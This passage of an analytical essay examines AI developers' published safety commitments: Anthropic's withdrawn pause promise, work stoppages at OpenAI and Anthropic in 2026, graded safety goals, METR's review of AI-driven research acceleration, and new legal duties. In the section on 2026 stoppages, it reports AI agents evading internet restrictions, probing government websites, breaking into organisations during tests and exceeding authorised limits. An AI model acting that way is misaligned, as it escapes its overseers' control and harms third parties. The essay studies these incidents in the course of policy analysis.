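The first promise fits the race model described earlier, in which a company with a large lead can be careful without falling behind. Neither promise applies if several companies are close together and only one is careless. In that situation, the pressure to skip safeguards may be greatest, and the old promise would have been hardest to keep. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too, but this leaves the decision open.

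### When a threshold costs too much to declare

Karnofsky and Anthropic also wanted the change because, as Williams and Freund explain it, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds. Declaring it would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. Not declaring it could have misled the public about the risk.

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a company is unsure whether its model has crossed a threshold. If it has and the company says nothing, there is a 50% chance that outsiders will find out, and the resulting loss of trust would be worth 100 to the company. If the company thinks it 40% likely that the model has crossed, its expected loss from silence is 0.4 × 0.5 × 100 = 20, so it will declare the threshold reached if the required safeguards cost 10. If declaring means a long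 pause that costs 80, the company will stay silent even if it is certain that the model has crossed, because its expected loss from silence is then only 50. A company that also cares about preventing harm would declare more often.

The same rule can therefore work well at one safety level and badly at the next. ASL-3 required safeguards that Anthropic could manage, and it adopted them before it had established that Opus 4 needed them. Version 2.0 had made this more likely by requiring Anthropic to act as though a model had passed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough from it. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the evidence was good enough, so if the required safeguards were very burdensome, they would still have had a reason to accept a weak argument that a model didn't need them.

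There is no public evidence that Anthropic concealed a crossed threshold. A company could also keep its promise and reduce the incentive to stay silent by letting an independent body decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. In the example above, the company can stay silent only because it makes the judgement itself. Withdrawing the promise leaves some of this incentive in place, because the remaining promises to delay apply only to models that Anthropic itself judges to be highly capable.

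### Who had relied on the promise

Many of the critics agreed that Anthropic should change its policy, but complained that people had made decisions because of the old one. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay from April 2026, collects their arguments. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but thought the company should be held accountable for breaking a promise.

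Habryka recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He argues that Anthropic benefited from this impression because people objected less to others working there. Ruben Bloom says employees told him in 2022 that Anthropic would not push forward the most advanced AI, and later pointed to the scaling policy instead.

These are critics' memories of private conversations, but one example is in writing. When someone complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior employee, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the sentence in bold. After the 2026 change, he maintained that he had only been describing the policy's conditions, and hadn't promised that they would never change. Both statements can be true, but someone deciding whether to join or support Anthropic would mainly want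 to know whether it would actually pause if those conditions were met, and they can't be sure of that if the company can change the conditions.

Another criticism is that a promise the company can revise at will was never a commitment. The company reports that the policy did speed up safeguards, so this criticism goes too far if it means the policy had no effect. It is more convincing about the pause, which depended on whether Anthropic's leaders would still want to stop when the time came. This is the problem of time inconsistency described earlier.

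Even well-informed people disagreed about what Anthropic would do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-time writer on the dangers of AI, says he never believed in the policy, and Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely. So by the definition used here, the promise was not clearly credible even before Anthropic withdrew it. Nobody has measured how many people took a job, invested or dropped a demand for regulation because of the promise.

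Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, defended the change by writing that the company had misjudged what the environment for policy and coordination would be like by 2026. The essay responds that a company whose promise depends on what others do should say so prominently from the start. It also credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to break the promise in practice.

Williams and Freund reached a mixed verdict. They first reacted negatively, because a promise to pause raised the reputational cost of releasing a model without adequate safeguards. An actual pause would also have sent a credible warning, and they doubt that a report admitting to high risk would get the same attention. They came to see the change more favourably after considering Anthropic's three main options:

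| Option | Their objection |
|---|---|
| Keep the promise and actually pause | Anthropic would fall behind and, in its own view, lose its ability to do safety research |
| Keep the promise but use the escape clause | Anthropic would have a reason to argue that it added little to the risk, even when it added a lot |
| Drop the promise, explain why and publish more about risks | Releases with unacceptable risks become more likely, and the company still largely grades itself |

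They prefer the third option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep. They note that Anthropic kept its existing protections. Their approval depends on how Anthropic carries out the new policy and how its rivals respond. They add that if this really is a collective action problem, Anthropic should campaign more for regulation.

### What other developers copied

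Some developers published frameworks like Anthropic's and, according to Anthropic, also installed filters similar to its own against requests for help with biological weapons. The filters are somewhat stronger evidence of Anthropic's influence than the frameworks, because developers are less likely to adopt a specific safeguard just to respond to public pressure. Rivals may still have developed the filters independently to deal with the same danger.

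OpenAI added its escape clause in April 2025, six months after Anthropic had widened its own. OpenAI must wait until a rival has released a dangerous model and then confirm that the risks have changed before using its clause, while Anthropic's could apply when a rival was about to pass a threshold. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute.

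Clauses like these can interact. Suppose a third company releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, and OpenAI lowers its own safeguards to a level slightly above that company's. Anthropic could cite two rivals without equivalent safeguards. Each company would be following its published policy, but protection would fall across the industry. Outsiders could at least see this happening because of the duty to announce any loosening.

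Williams and Freund feared that other developers would treat Anthropic's 2026 change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. So far, there is little evidence that this has happened. Meta and Microsoft both loosened parts of their frameworks in 2026, according to Zhu's comparison, but no developer appears to have publicly cited Anthropic's change as its reason. When OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its framework, Axios linked the decision to the growing abilities of the company's models.

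Anthropic's change may have made it less embarrassing for rivals to weaken their own promises. A rival that did so wouldn't need to mention Anthropic, and might prefer not to, so any influence would be hard to detect from public statements.

### What stopped work in 2026

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model is the clearest case of a published threshold slowing development. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. It had concluded this the night before, after several days of test results and expert advice.

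Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI would slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. OpenAI had also voluntarily told the US government that it planned to delay the release. Axios suggested that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of hacking risks.

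OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Two days later it began giving selected customers access to Astra, the news agency AFP reported. The release began less than four weeks after the first announcement.

OpenAI declared its highest level even though doing so would delay an important product, which is evidence against the simplest version of the argument that developers avoid declaring thresholds when this would hold up their products. But the company apparently believed it could build the safeguards within weeks. Hacking may also be easier to test than biological weapons, since researchers can let a model search for real security flaws in a controlled setting. The case therefore doesn't show that a developer would declare a threshold whose safeguards might take years.

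On 18 August OpenAI announced a wider pause. It had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI said it was strengthening its safeguards because of the evidence about Astra and the attack on Hugging Face, in which Astra had not taken part. It did not say in its statement whether the threshold or the attack alone would have led it to act.

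Anthropic also stopped some work that summer, although it had withdrawn its general promise to pause. In a post on 31 August, it said that it had halted external hacking tests and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had revealed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported. Those break-ins are the most likely reason for the pause.

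In late September OpenAI announced a pause in all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. Press reports differ on the cause. The Press Trust of India traced the pause to an incident during training on 20 September, when an agent (an AI system that acts on its own) got around internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. In both accounts, OpenAI was responding to something its systems had already done.

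Days later, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. This is a fault in the model's behaviour, so a threshold based only on ability would not have detected it.

| What stopped | What triggered it | Did a published threshold play a part? |
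|---|---|---|
| Some of OpenAI's work on Astra, 7 August | Internal tests and expert advice on hacking ability | Yes |
| Some OpenAI training, announced 18 August | The Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra | Partly |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments, disclosed 31 August | Probably break-ins during tests | None known |
| OpenAI's work with tools on its most capable models, late September | Agents getting around restrictions or probing websites | None known |
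| OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra, reported 28 September | Internal tests of the model's behaviour | None known |

Incidents triggered or contributed to three of the five stops. They may persuade people inside a company more than thresholds do, because nobody has to argue about whether the danger is real. But they come after a failure, while a threshold can prompt action before anything goes wrong, as it did with Astra. Incidents may also lead companies to prepare for a repeat of the last accident and neglect dangers that give no warning.

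Five cases at two companies within two months can't establish how often thresholds work. A framework may also have helped in cases that involved no threshold, by requiring the monitoring that revealed a problem or by giving safety staff more authority. But companies under public scrutiny after an attack might have stopped work even without a published framework.

These stops were also smaller than the pause Anthropic had promised in 2023. Most covered only part of a company's work, and those that had ended by early October had lasted only weeks. Each company acted alone, without requiring rivals to slow down, so the stops didn't solve the main problem behind Anthropic's change.

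Anthropic and OpenAI did agree on a measure that could make future stops easier to check. On 12 September, in "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed on its own to bringing in outside evaluators, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it.

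This pledge was easier to match than a pause, because having evaluators hurts a company much less than falling behind does. Evaluators could still make a later promise to pause more credible. From inside the company, they may be able to see whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether work has stopped, which outsiders have so far had to take largely on trust. How much this helps will depend on what the evaluators are allowed to see and whether they can publish their findings without the company's permission.

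## What happened to dated safety goals and a measured threshold

When Anthropic withdrew its unconditional promise to pause, it relied more on two other kinds of target. It published a list of dated safety goals and promised regular reports on whether its models had reached certain capability thresholds. By mid-November 2026, Anthropic had closed five of the eight goals it set in February and had told investors that it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress.

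### Eight goals and their grades

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap contains the company's goals and a dated log of changes. Its *Previous goals* page keeps the old wording of goals the company has closed or meaningfully changed. The record below comes from these two pages.

| Goal set in February 2026 | Target date | Stated confidence | Later changes | Anthropic's own grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
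| Begin one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | High | Two follow-on goals, one with a deadline that moved | Completed by 2 April; follow-on goals "broadly achieved" |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | High | Anthropic decided against a follow-on goal | Completed |
| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | None given | Two new policy goals in October | Completed as of 8 July |
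| Uphold Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | High for some parts, moderate for others | New wording in July on when to update the public text | Retired on 19 October |
| Beat the bug bounty at finding flaws in safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | None | Completed on 6 October 2026 |
| Investigate attacks automatically | 1 January 2027 | Not in the archive | None recorded | Open |
| Reach an "eyes on everything" state | 1 January 2027 | Not in the archive | None recorded | Open |
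| Strengthen security across the company | 1 July 2027 | Not in the archive | Two areas added in October | Open |

Anthropic graded four of the five closed goals as completed, but some were easier than others. Two of them were to choose a few projects and to write a report, which a company can do simply by deciding to. Anthropic was highly confident about both and finished them on time or within a day.

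The report concerned "zero data retention", an arrangement in which Anthropic doesn't store a customer's conversations. This protects sensitive information but makes misuse harder to detect. In its short description of the goal, Anthropic promised to set new goals based on the report, but the detailed version allowed it to announce instead that it wouldn't. It made that announcement on 5 May, explaining that it was already starting a major project on data retention for some future models and that a public deadline wouldn't help. Anthropic therefore met the detailed version of the goal but only half of the short one. The report is internal, so outsiders can't tell whether it improved any safeguards.

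The policy goal called for "ambitious policy proposals" without defining "ambitious". A week after the deadline, Anthropic decided that its Advanced AI Framework met the goal. The two goals that replaced this one are easier to check. The first is a proposal on how governments can support outside evaluators, which Anthropic plans to publish by 15 December 2026. The second is the framework mentioned earlier on the pace of AI development, due by 15 January 2027.

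The bug bounty goal was harder, and Anthropic met it almost three months early. It built an automated system that searches for *jailbreaks*, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards, and compared it with the people who took part in its bug bounties between April and September. The comparison paired each of eight bounty questions with each of three generations of the filters that block help with biological weapons. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 pairs and matched it in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

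If Anthropic scored the entries fairly, such a one-sided result is unlikely to be luck. But the comparison was narrower than the original goal, which also covered chemical weapons. The goal also referred to the *collective* abilities of all the participants, and hundreds of people may find many kinds of flaw that the best single entry doesn't reveal. Anthropic judged that its own findings were more substantial in aggregate, which was the test it had set, and plans to publish more detail. Meeting this goal shows that Anthropic can find weaknesses in its filters quickly, not that the filters are strong. Finding the weaknesses makes people safer only if the company then fixes them.

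### A deadline that moved and a goal that Anthropic retired

In April Anthropic turned its security goal into two projects, one of which was a small mock-up of how the company would work under extreme security, with isolated networks and strict physical controls. Anthropic promised to list the necessary components by 15 May, with early estimates of costs and timelines. Ten days before the deadline, it moved the date to 30 September to put the same people and money into its broader security work.

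In October Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of this goal. It had built prototype environments and made the inventory, but hadn't focused on the physical controls. It met part of the goal as originally worded, more than four months late. The project may still have been useful. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it was planning to run some of its models in isolated environments in the near future.

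The other project was a way to prove which model weights had produced a given output, so that Anthropic would notice if an attacker had altered a model. The company built a prototype by the September deadline and judged that it had "broadly achieved the second goal in full", which leaves unclear whether anything was missing. It also replaced the term "provable inference" with "inference verification", which is a weaker claim than proof. This may be good engineering, as Anthropic now thinks there are several ways to get the assurance it wants.

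Anthropic retired the constitution goal 18 days after its target date and reported on each of its parts. It had kept the public text up to date and used interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, more in its safety assessments. It had tested its own safety arguments less extensively than it intended. It had checked a sample of its training data against the constitution, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped doing this check routinely.

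This goal was partly met and then withdrawn. Many of the companies with 2020 emissions targets stopped reporting on them, whereas Anthropic left the old goal in its archive and explained what it had and hadn't done. It plans to publish more about which goals are most useful for alignment, but it hasn't set a new date.

### What a company can establish by grading itself

Anthropic's admissions are the most credible part of the record, because the company had little to gain by inventing them. Its claims of success are weaker evidence, but they still have some value because all its full-time employees can read the complete Roadmap, and one of them might leak that a grade was false.

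A grade can't show whether the goal was ambitious. For example, Anthropic wrote in February that its practices were already fairly similar to what the constitution goal required. A grade also can't show that publishing a goal caused the work. Anthropic describes the Roadmap as a forcing function, but it dropped the idea of a new data retention goal because it expected internal processes to provide enough pressure.

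Outsiders also can't easily check the reasons for a delay. Anthropic has committed to avoid making goals less ambitious "because we simply can't execute". A delay caused by moving people to more urgent security work is consistent with that commitment, but a company that had fallen behind could give the same explanation.

Anthropic said it was highly confident about two whole goals, and it met both. Two cases are too few for readers to judge how far to trust its forecasts. If "highly confident" meant a 70% chance for each goal, Anthropic would still have met both about half the time.

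Anyone can already use the archive to find the physical controls in the April text and see that they are missing from the October result. Without it, a reader in November would see the new and open goals but would have to trust the company's summary of the rest. The log also helps readers recognise harmless changes. In July, Anthropic corrected a deadline from 15 to 30 September, and the May entry shows that the earlier date was a typing error.

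A more significant change in July gave Anthropic more time to update its public constitution. It had promised to do so within 90 days of changing the constitution internally. The 90 days now start when it deploys a model trained on the new version, which could be months later. Anthropic called this a clarification, but its log described both the old and new terms, so readers can judge for themselves. Zhu found that changelogs often leave out this kind of detail.

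The archive also has no earlier version of the company-wide security goal, although Anthropic added two areas to the goal in October.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

An older promise shows how hard it is to judge a target without this kind of record. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems. It promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this work over those four years. *Compute* is the computing power AI researchers need for their experiments.

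OpenAI promised the team 20% of the resources it had secured "to date", meaning by July 2023, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of its total as the company grew. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, it owed the team 20, which would be only 2% of the total once it had 1,000. OpenAI also didn't specify how much the team would get each year, so it could have provided very little at first without clearly breaking the promise.

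OpenAI published neither the total nor the amount it gave the team, so outsiders couldn't check its progress. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team that month. *Fortune* then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests.

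These accounts come partly from people who had left after disagreements, and the four years had not ended. But OpenAI could have settled the question by publishing each year how much compute it had promised and how much it had delivered. Those figures would have revealed any shortfall well before anyone resigned.

### A threshold at twice the normal pace

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is an early warning. If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, dangerous abilities may arrive before anyone has built safeguards against them.

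Anthropic first measured the pace of progress against 2018–2024 and clarified this wording in April. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists another update among the policy changes since the previous report.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains the resulting definition. Anthropic can meet the threshold with a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It can also meet it if it will "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, under three conditions:

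- The pace is double what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and double the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help.
- Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or compute.
- If the trend continues, it is likely to bring even greater acceleration.

The measured speed-up depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose a score for AI capabilities rose by 10 points a year at first, by 13 after the company hired more people, and by 24 once AI was doing much of the research. The final pace is 2.4 times the original one, but only 1.85 times the fastest pace without AI. This problem arises in practice, because Anthropic was fairly confident that its speed-up in 2025 had come from factors other than AI.

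The new baseline makes the threshold harder to reach, but the word "expect" lets Anthropic declare it reached earlier. Google DeepMind's revised threshold, by contrast, applies only once AI has accelerated progress. There is good reason to include expectations, because test scores show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than test scores.

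### An outside check on a figure just below two

METR (2026) had already reviewed Anthropic's previous report on this risk in May. It agreed that the danger of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but considered Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The company had relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse answer options, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it, and recommended reporting earlier signs of progress.

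In August Anthropic did report such signs. According to Zinner, it wrote that they pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2" and concluded that its models hadn't reached the threshold. METR, which read both the full report and the public one, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the threshold already.

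METR calculated that the figures in the private report implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. The public report's phrase "less than a factor of 2" was therefore accurate, but someone who read only that report could have assumed 1.2 or 1.5. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking that the models hadn't crossed the threshold by July.

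METR published a broader study the same day, based on about 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviews with staff. Its main estimate, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* compares this with figures from two *system cards*, the reports Anthropic publishes with new models.

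| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's August report, public version | Less than 2 |
| METR's calculation from the private version | 1.97 |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5 |
| System card for a Claude Haiku model | About 1.7 |
| METR's estimate from test scores, November | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's overall judgement, November | About 2 (range 1.3 to 3) |

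These figures cover different models and periods, so they don't track one measure over time. But they show that nobody can measure the pace precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. If the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, whether a company has reached the threshold is largely a matter of judgement.

METR had better evidence than the public partly because it could see three unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that one of them, Mythos, was a single jump and that the pace hadn't otherwise changed. The unreleased models' scores make that argument hard to believe.

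The cause of the acceleration is less certain than its size. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports METR's best guess that about 80% of the current speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but METR doubted that they could have sustained it for so long. In informal polls and interviews, employees using the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR had warned in May that such surveys rarely produce reliable estimates.

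Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of the scaling policy, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. Rivals probably could use them, but the redactions also protect Anthropic from criticism.

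Deeper access seems to have made full publication harder. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) described a much lighter review, based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing, and the three METR researchers didn't change their conclusions. The November reviewers saw much more but could publish less of what they saw. They were allowed to reveal whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether their findings depended on the redacted material, so readers at least know what kinds of evidence are missing.

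NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work. But METR relies on AI companies, including Anthropic, for free access to their models, including for its own research. This may make it hesitant to offend Anthropic, though its finding about the July models was unwelcome enough to suggest that it didn't hold back much.

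### Three versions of the prospectus

To prepare to sell shares to the public for the first time, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), on 26 October, and amended it twice. The statement contains the prospectus, where investors can read about the company's business and risks. Zinner compared the passages on accelerating research in all three filings.

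| Date of filing | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It "may not identify a significant acceleration" until afterwards |
| 2 November | It had "in the past not identified" such an acceleration until afterwards, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had "made a determination that we have met this threshold" |

In the last version of the prospectus, Anthropic based its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. It also deleted a sentence saying that it hadn't designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. The day before, in the system card for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that the model didn't appear to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the system card covers one model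 and the prospectus covers the direction of the company's research.

Anthropic's forecasts are therefore the main evidence for the decision, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it couldn't share. Anthropic also didn't say in the filing which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. As a result, people outside the company can't assess its conclusion.

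METR published its findings between the two amendments, but the timing doesn't prove that the findings changed Anthropic's mind. The company had already warned on 2 November that it might soon meet the threshold, and it had the same data as METR. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* cautions that companies revise these documents for several reasons, including questions from the regulator, new developments and their own choices about what to disclose.

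Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page as of 12 November. People who followed the company's safety pages could therefore miss that it had met one of its main safety thresholds, which investors could learn from the amended prospectus. The news may have appeared in the prospectus first because companies have a legal reason to be careful about what they tell investors. All three versions are public, so readers could also see what Anthropic had added and deleted.

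### What meeting the threshold required

Meeting the threshold didn't require Anthropic to stop. Under its policy, the company plans to have strong internal monitoring, ambitious security research, regular assessments of how its models behave, and attacks on its own safeguards that outperform its bug bounties in place by that point. Its risk reports must describe progress on these plans, and outside reviewers examine them.

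These plans overlap with the Roadmap. Anthropic thought that AI might dramatically accelerate research as early as the start of 2027, and expected to have achieved most of its goals by then. It declared the threshold met seven weeks before the end of 2026, a little earlier than its timetable had assumed. At that point it had finished the bug bounty and policy goals, broadly finished the two security projects, and retired the constitution goal. The monitoring and automated investigation goals were still open, with deadlines on 1 January. Anthropic may still complete them before the models it expects arrive.

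The policy's two remaining promises to delay development concern a model that can dramatically accelerate research, so it isn't clear whether they take effect when Anthropic only expects to have such a model. The company told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and would report further.

The essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* had already raised this difficulty, objecting that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety but also decides what counts as one. Outside review weakens this criticism of the measurement, because METR openly disagreed with the company's public account. The criticism still applies to how Anthropic responds to the measurement, since METR can't require it to slow down.

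Anthropic's finances would also make a long stop expensive. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the company has committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. About $70.7 billion of this is due in the year to September 2027. In the stop-rule condition described earlier, bills this large raise the company's gain from carrying on.

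### How investors and commentators reacted

The decision does not appear to have deterred investors. On the day it disclosed the decision, Anthropic proposed selling its shares for $70 to $78 each. The Lithuanian broadcaster TV3 reported in *„Claude“ kūrėja žengia į biržą* that the company then sold 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, or about $83 each.

The sale can't show what investors thought of the threshold. Anthropic's quarterly revenue had risen from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year, which could easily have outweighed everything else. The company also announced its price range and the threshold decision on the same day, so there is no price from before the decision to compare.

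Investors may even have welcomed the news. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the original filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. On that reading, the safety threshold is also a business milestone. Shareholders who see it that way are unlikely to punish the company for continuing after passing it.

Commentators on AI safety were far more alarmed, mostly by METR's findings. *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck*, from the Swedish news service Omni, quotes the forecaster Eli Lifland, who was very worried that humanity could lose control of its future within three to twelve months. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Mowshowitz wasn't surprised by the speed-up, but noted that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial one. Another researcher, Ryan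 Greenblatt, had predicted a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

Outside measurement therefore changed even well-informed people's beliefs, which Anthropic's phrase "less than a factor of 2" had apparently not done in August. Their expectations became less settled but probably more accurate. The published threshold helped by giving METR and its readers a common figure to compare with the evidence.

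Omni also reports calls to share METR's full report with at least the US Congress. McCandlish has promised that Anthropic will publish its own analysis of where it stands relative to its policy and what new safety measures it will take.

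## What changes when published targets carry legal duties

A developer that broke its own safety framework used to risk mainly its reputation. Since January 2026, California has also been able to sue it. New York gains a similar power in January 2027, and the European Union can fine developers that break its rules. All three let developers write most of their own targets, so the laws increase the penalties for breaking targets more than they change the targets themselves.

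### What the three sets of rules require

California's SB 53 applies most strictly to *large frontier developers*, companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). These companies must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework describing their approach to ten subjects. These include safeguards, outside assessment, security, the risks of models they use internally, and capability thresholds, which the law doesn't set.

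The law covers only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

If a company materially changes its framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't have to give notice beforehand. The wording therefore seems to allow a company to loosen a requirement, release a model that would have breached it, and explain the change three weeks later.

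New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of this text but requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject. Companies must also file a disclosure statement with a state office. The statement names the company, its main owners and its contacts, but doesn't list its safety targets.

In Europe, companies can show that they meet the AI Act's legal duties by following a Code of Practice or by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies that sign the Code commit to creating, implementing and updating a "state-of-the-art" framework that keeps the risks from their models acceptable. They give the framework to the EU's AI Office but need to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

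| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| Duty to follow the framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, for companies that sign the Code |
| Duty when the framework changes | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | The same | Send the update to the AI Office within five business days, with a changelog saying how and why it changed |
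| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who can seek the penalty | State Attorney General | State Attorney General | European Commission |

The European fines are for breaches of the Act. A company that signs the Code and then ignores its own framework loses its simplest way to show that it complies with the Act, but doesn't automatically owe a fine.

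California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both became milder during negotiations. California lowered SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a State Assembly analysis. New York lowered its penalties from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the state also dropped a requirement for outside audits.

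### Which published statements become enforceable

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework. It also prohibits "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, how the company manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework. This prohibition applies wherever the company makes the statement, including in an interview or a voluntary policy. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, but the duty to follow the framework has no such exemption.

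| Published statement | Can California penalise a failure to do it? | Can California penalise a misleading claim about it? |
|---|---|---|
| A safeguard promised in the SB 53 framework | Yes | Yes |
| A pause commitment in a separate voluntary policy | Probably not | Yes, if the claim concerns catastrophic risk |
| A dated goal, such as those on Anthropic's Roadmap | Probably not | Yes, if the claim concerns catastrophic risk |
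| A rule about everyday behaviour in a model specification | No, unless the framework includes it | Usually not under SB 53, but consumer law may apply |

If a developer voluntarily promises to delay any dangerous model, then announces that it has changed its mind and releases one, it has probably broken only a voluntary promise. But if it keeps advertising the promise after deciding to release the model, it may have misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk.

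The table uses the word "probably" because SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for dealing with catastrophic risk. A voluntary policy could fit that description whatever the company calls it. It isn't yet clear whether a company can choose which of its documents counts as its framework.

### Claims to consumers and investors

Older laws cover some statements that SB 53 does not. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A developer that advertised independent testing of every model, but skipped it for one, could be liable even if that model posed no catastrophic risk. The agency would struggle to disprove a claim as vague as "we take safety seriously". It usually responds to a first offence with an order, and can seek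 fines if the company breaks it.

Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can themselves sue for their losses if the company's registration statement was misleading about an important fact, without having to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Anthropic sold $81.3 billion of shares in its offering. If a misleading statement about safety later caused their price to fall 5%, the buyers would lose about $4 billion, or 4,000 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation.

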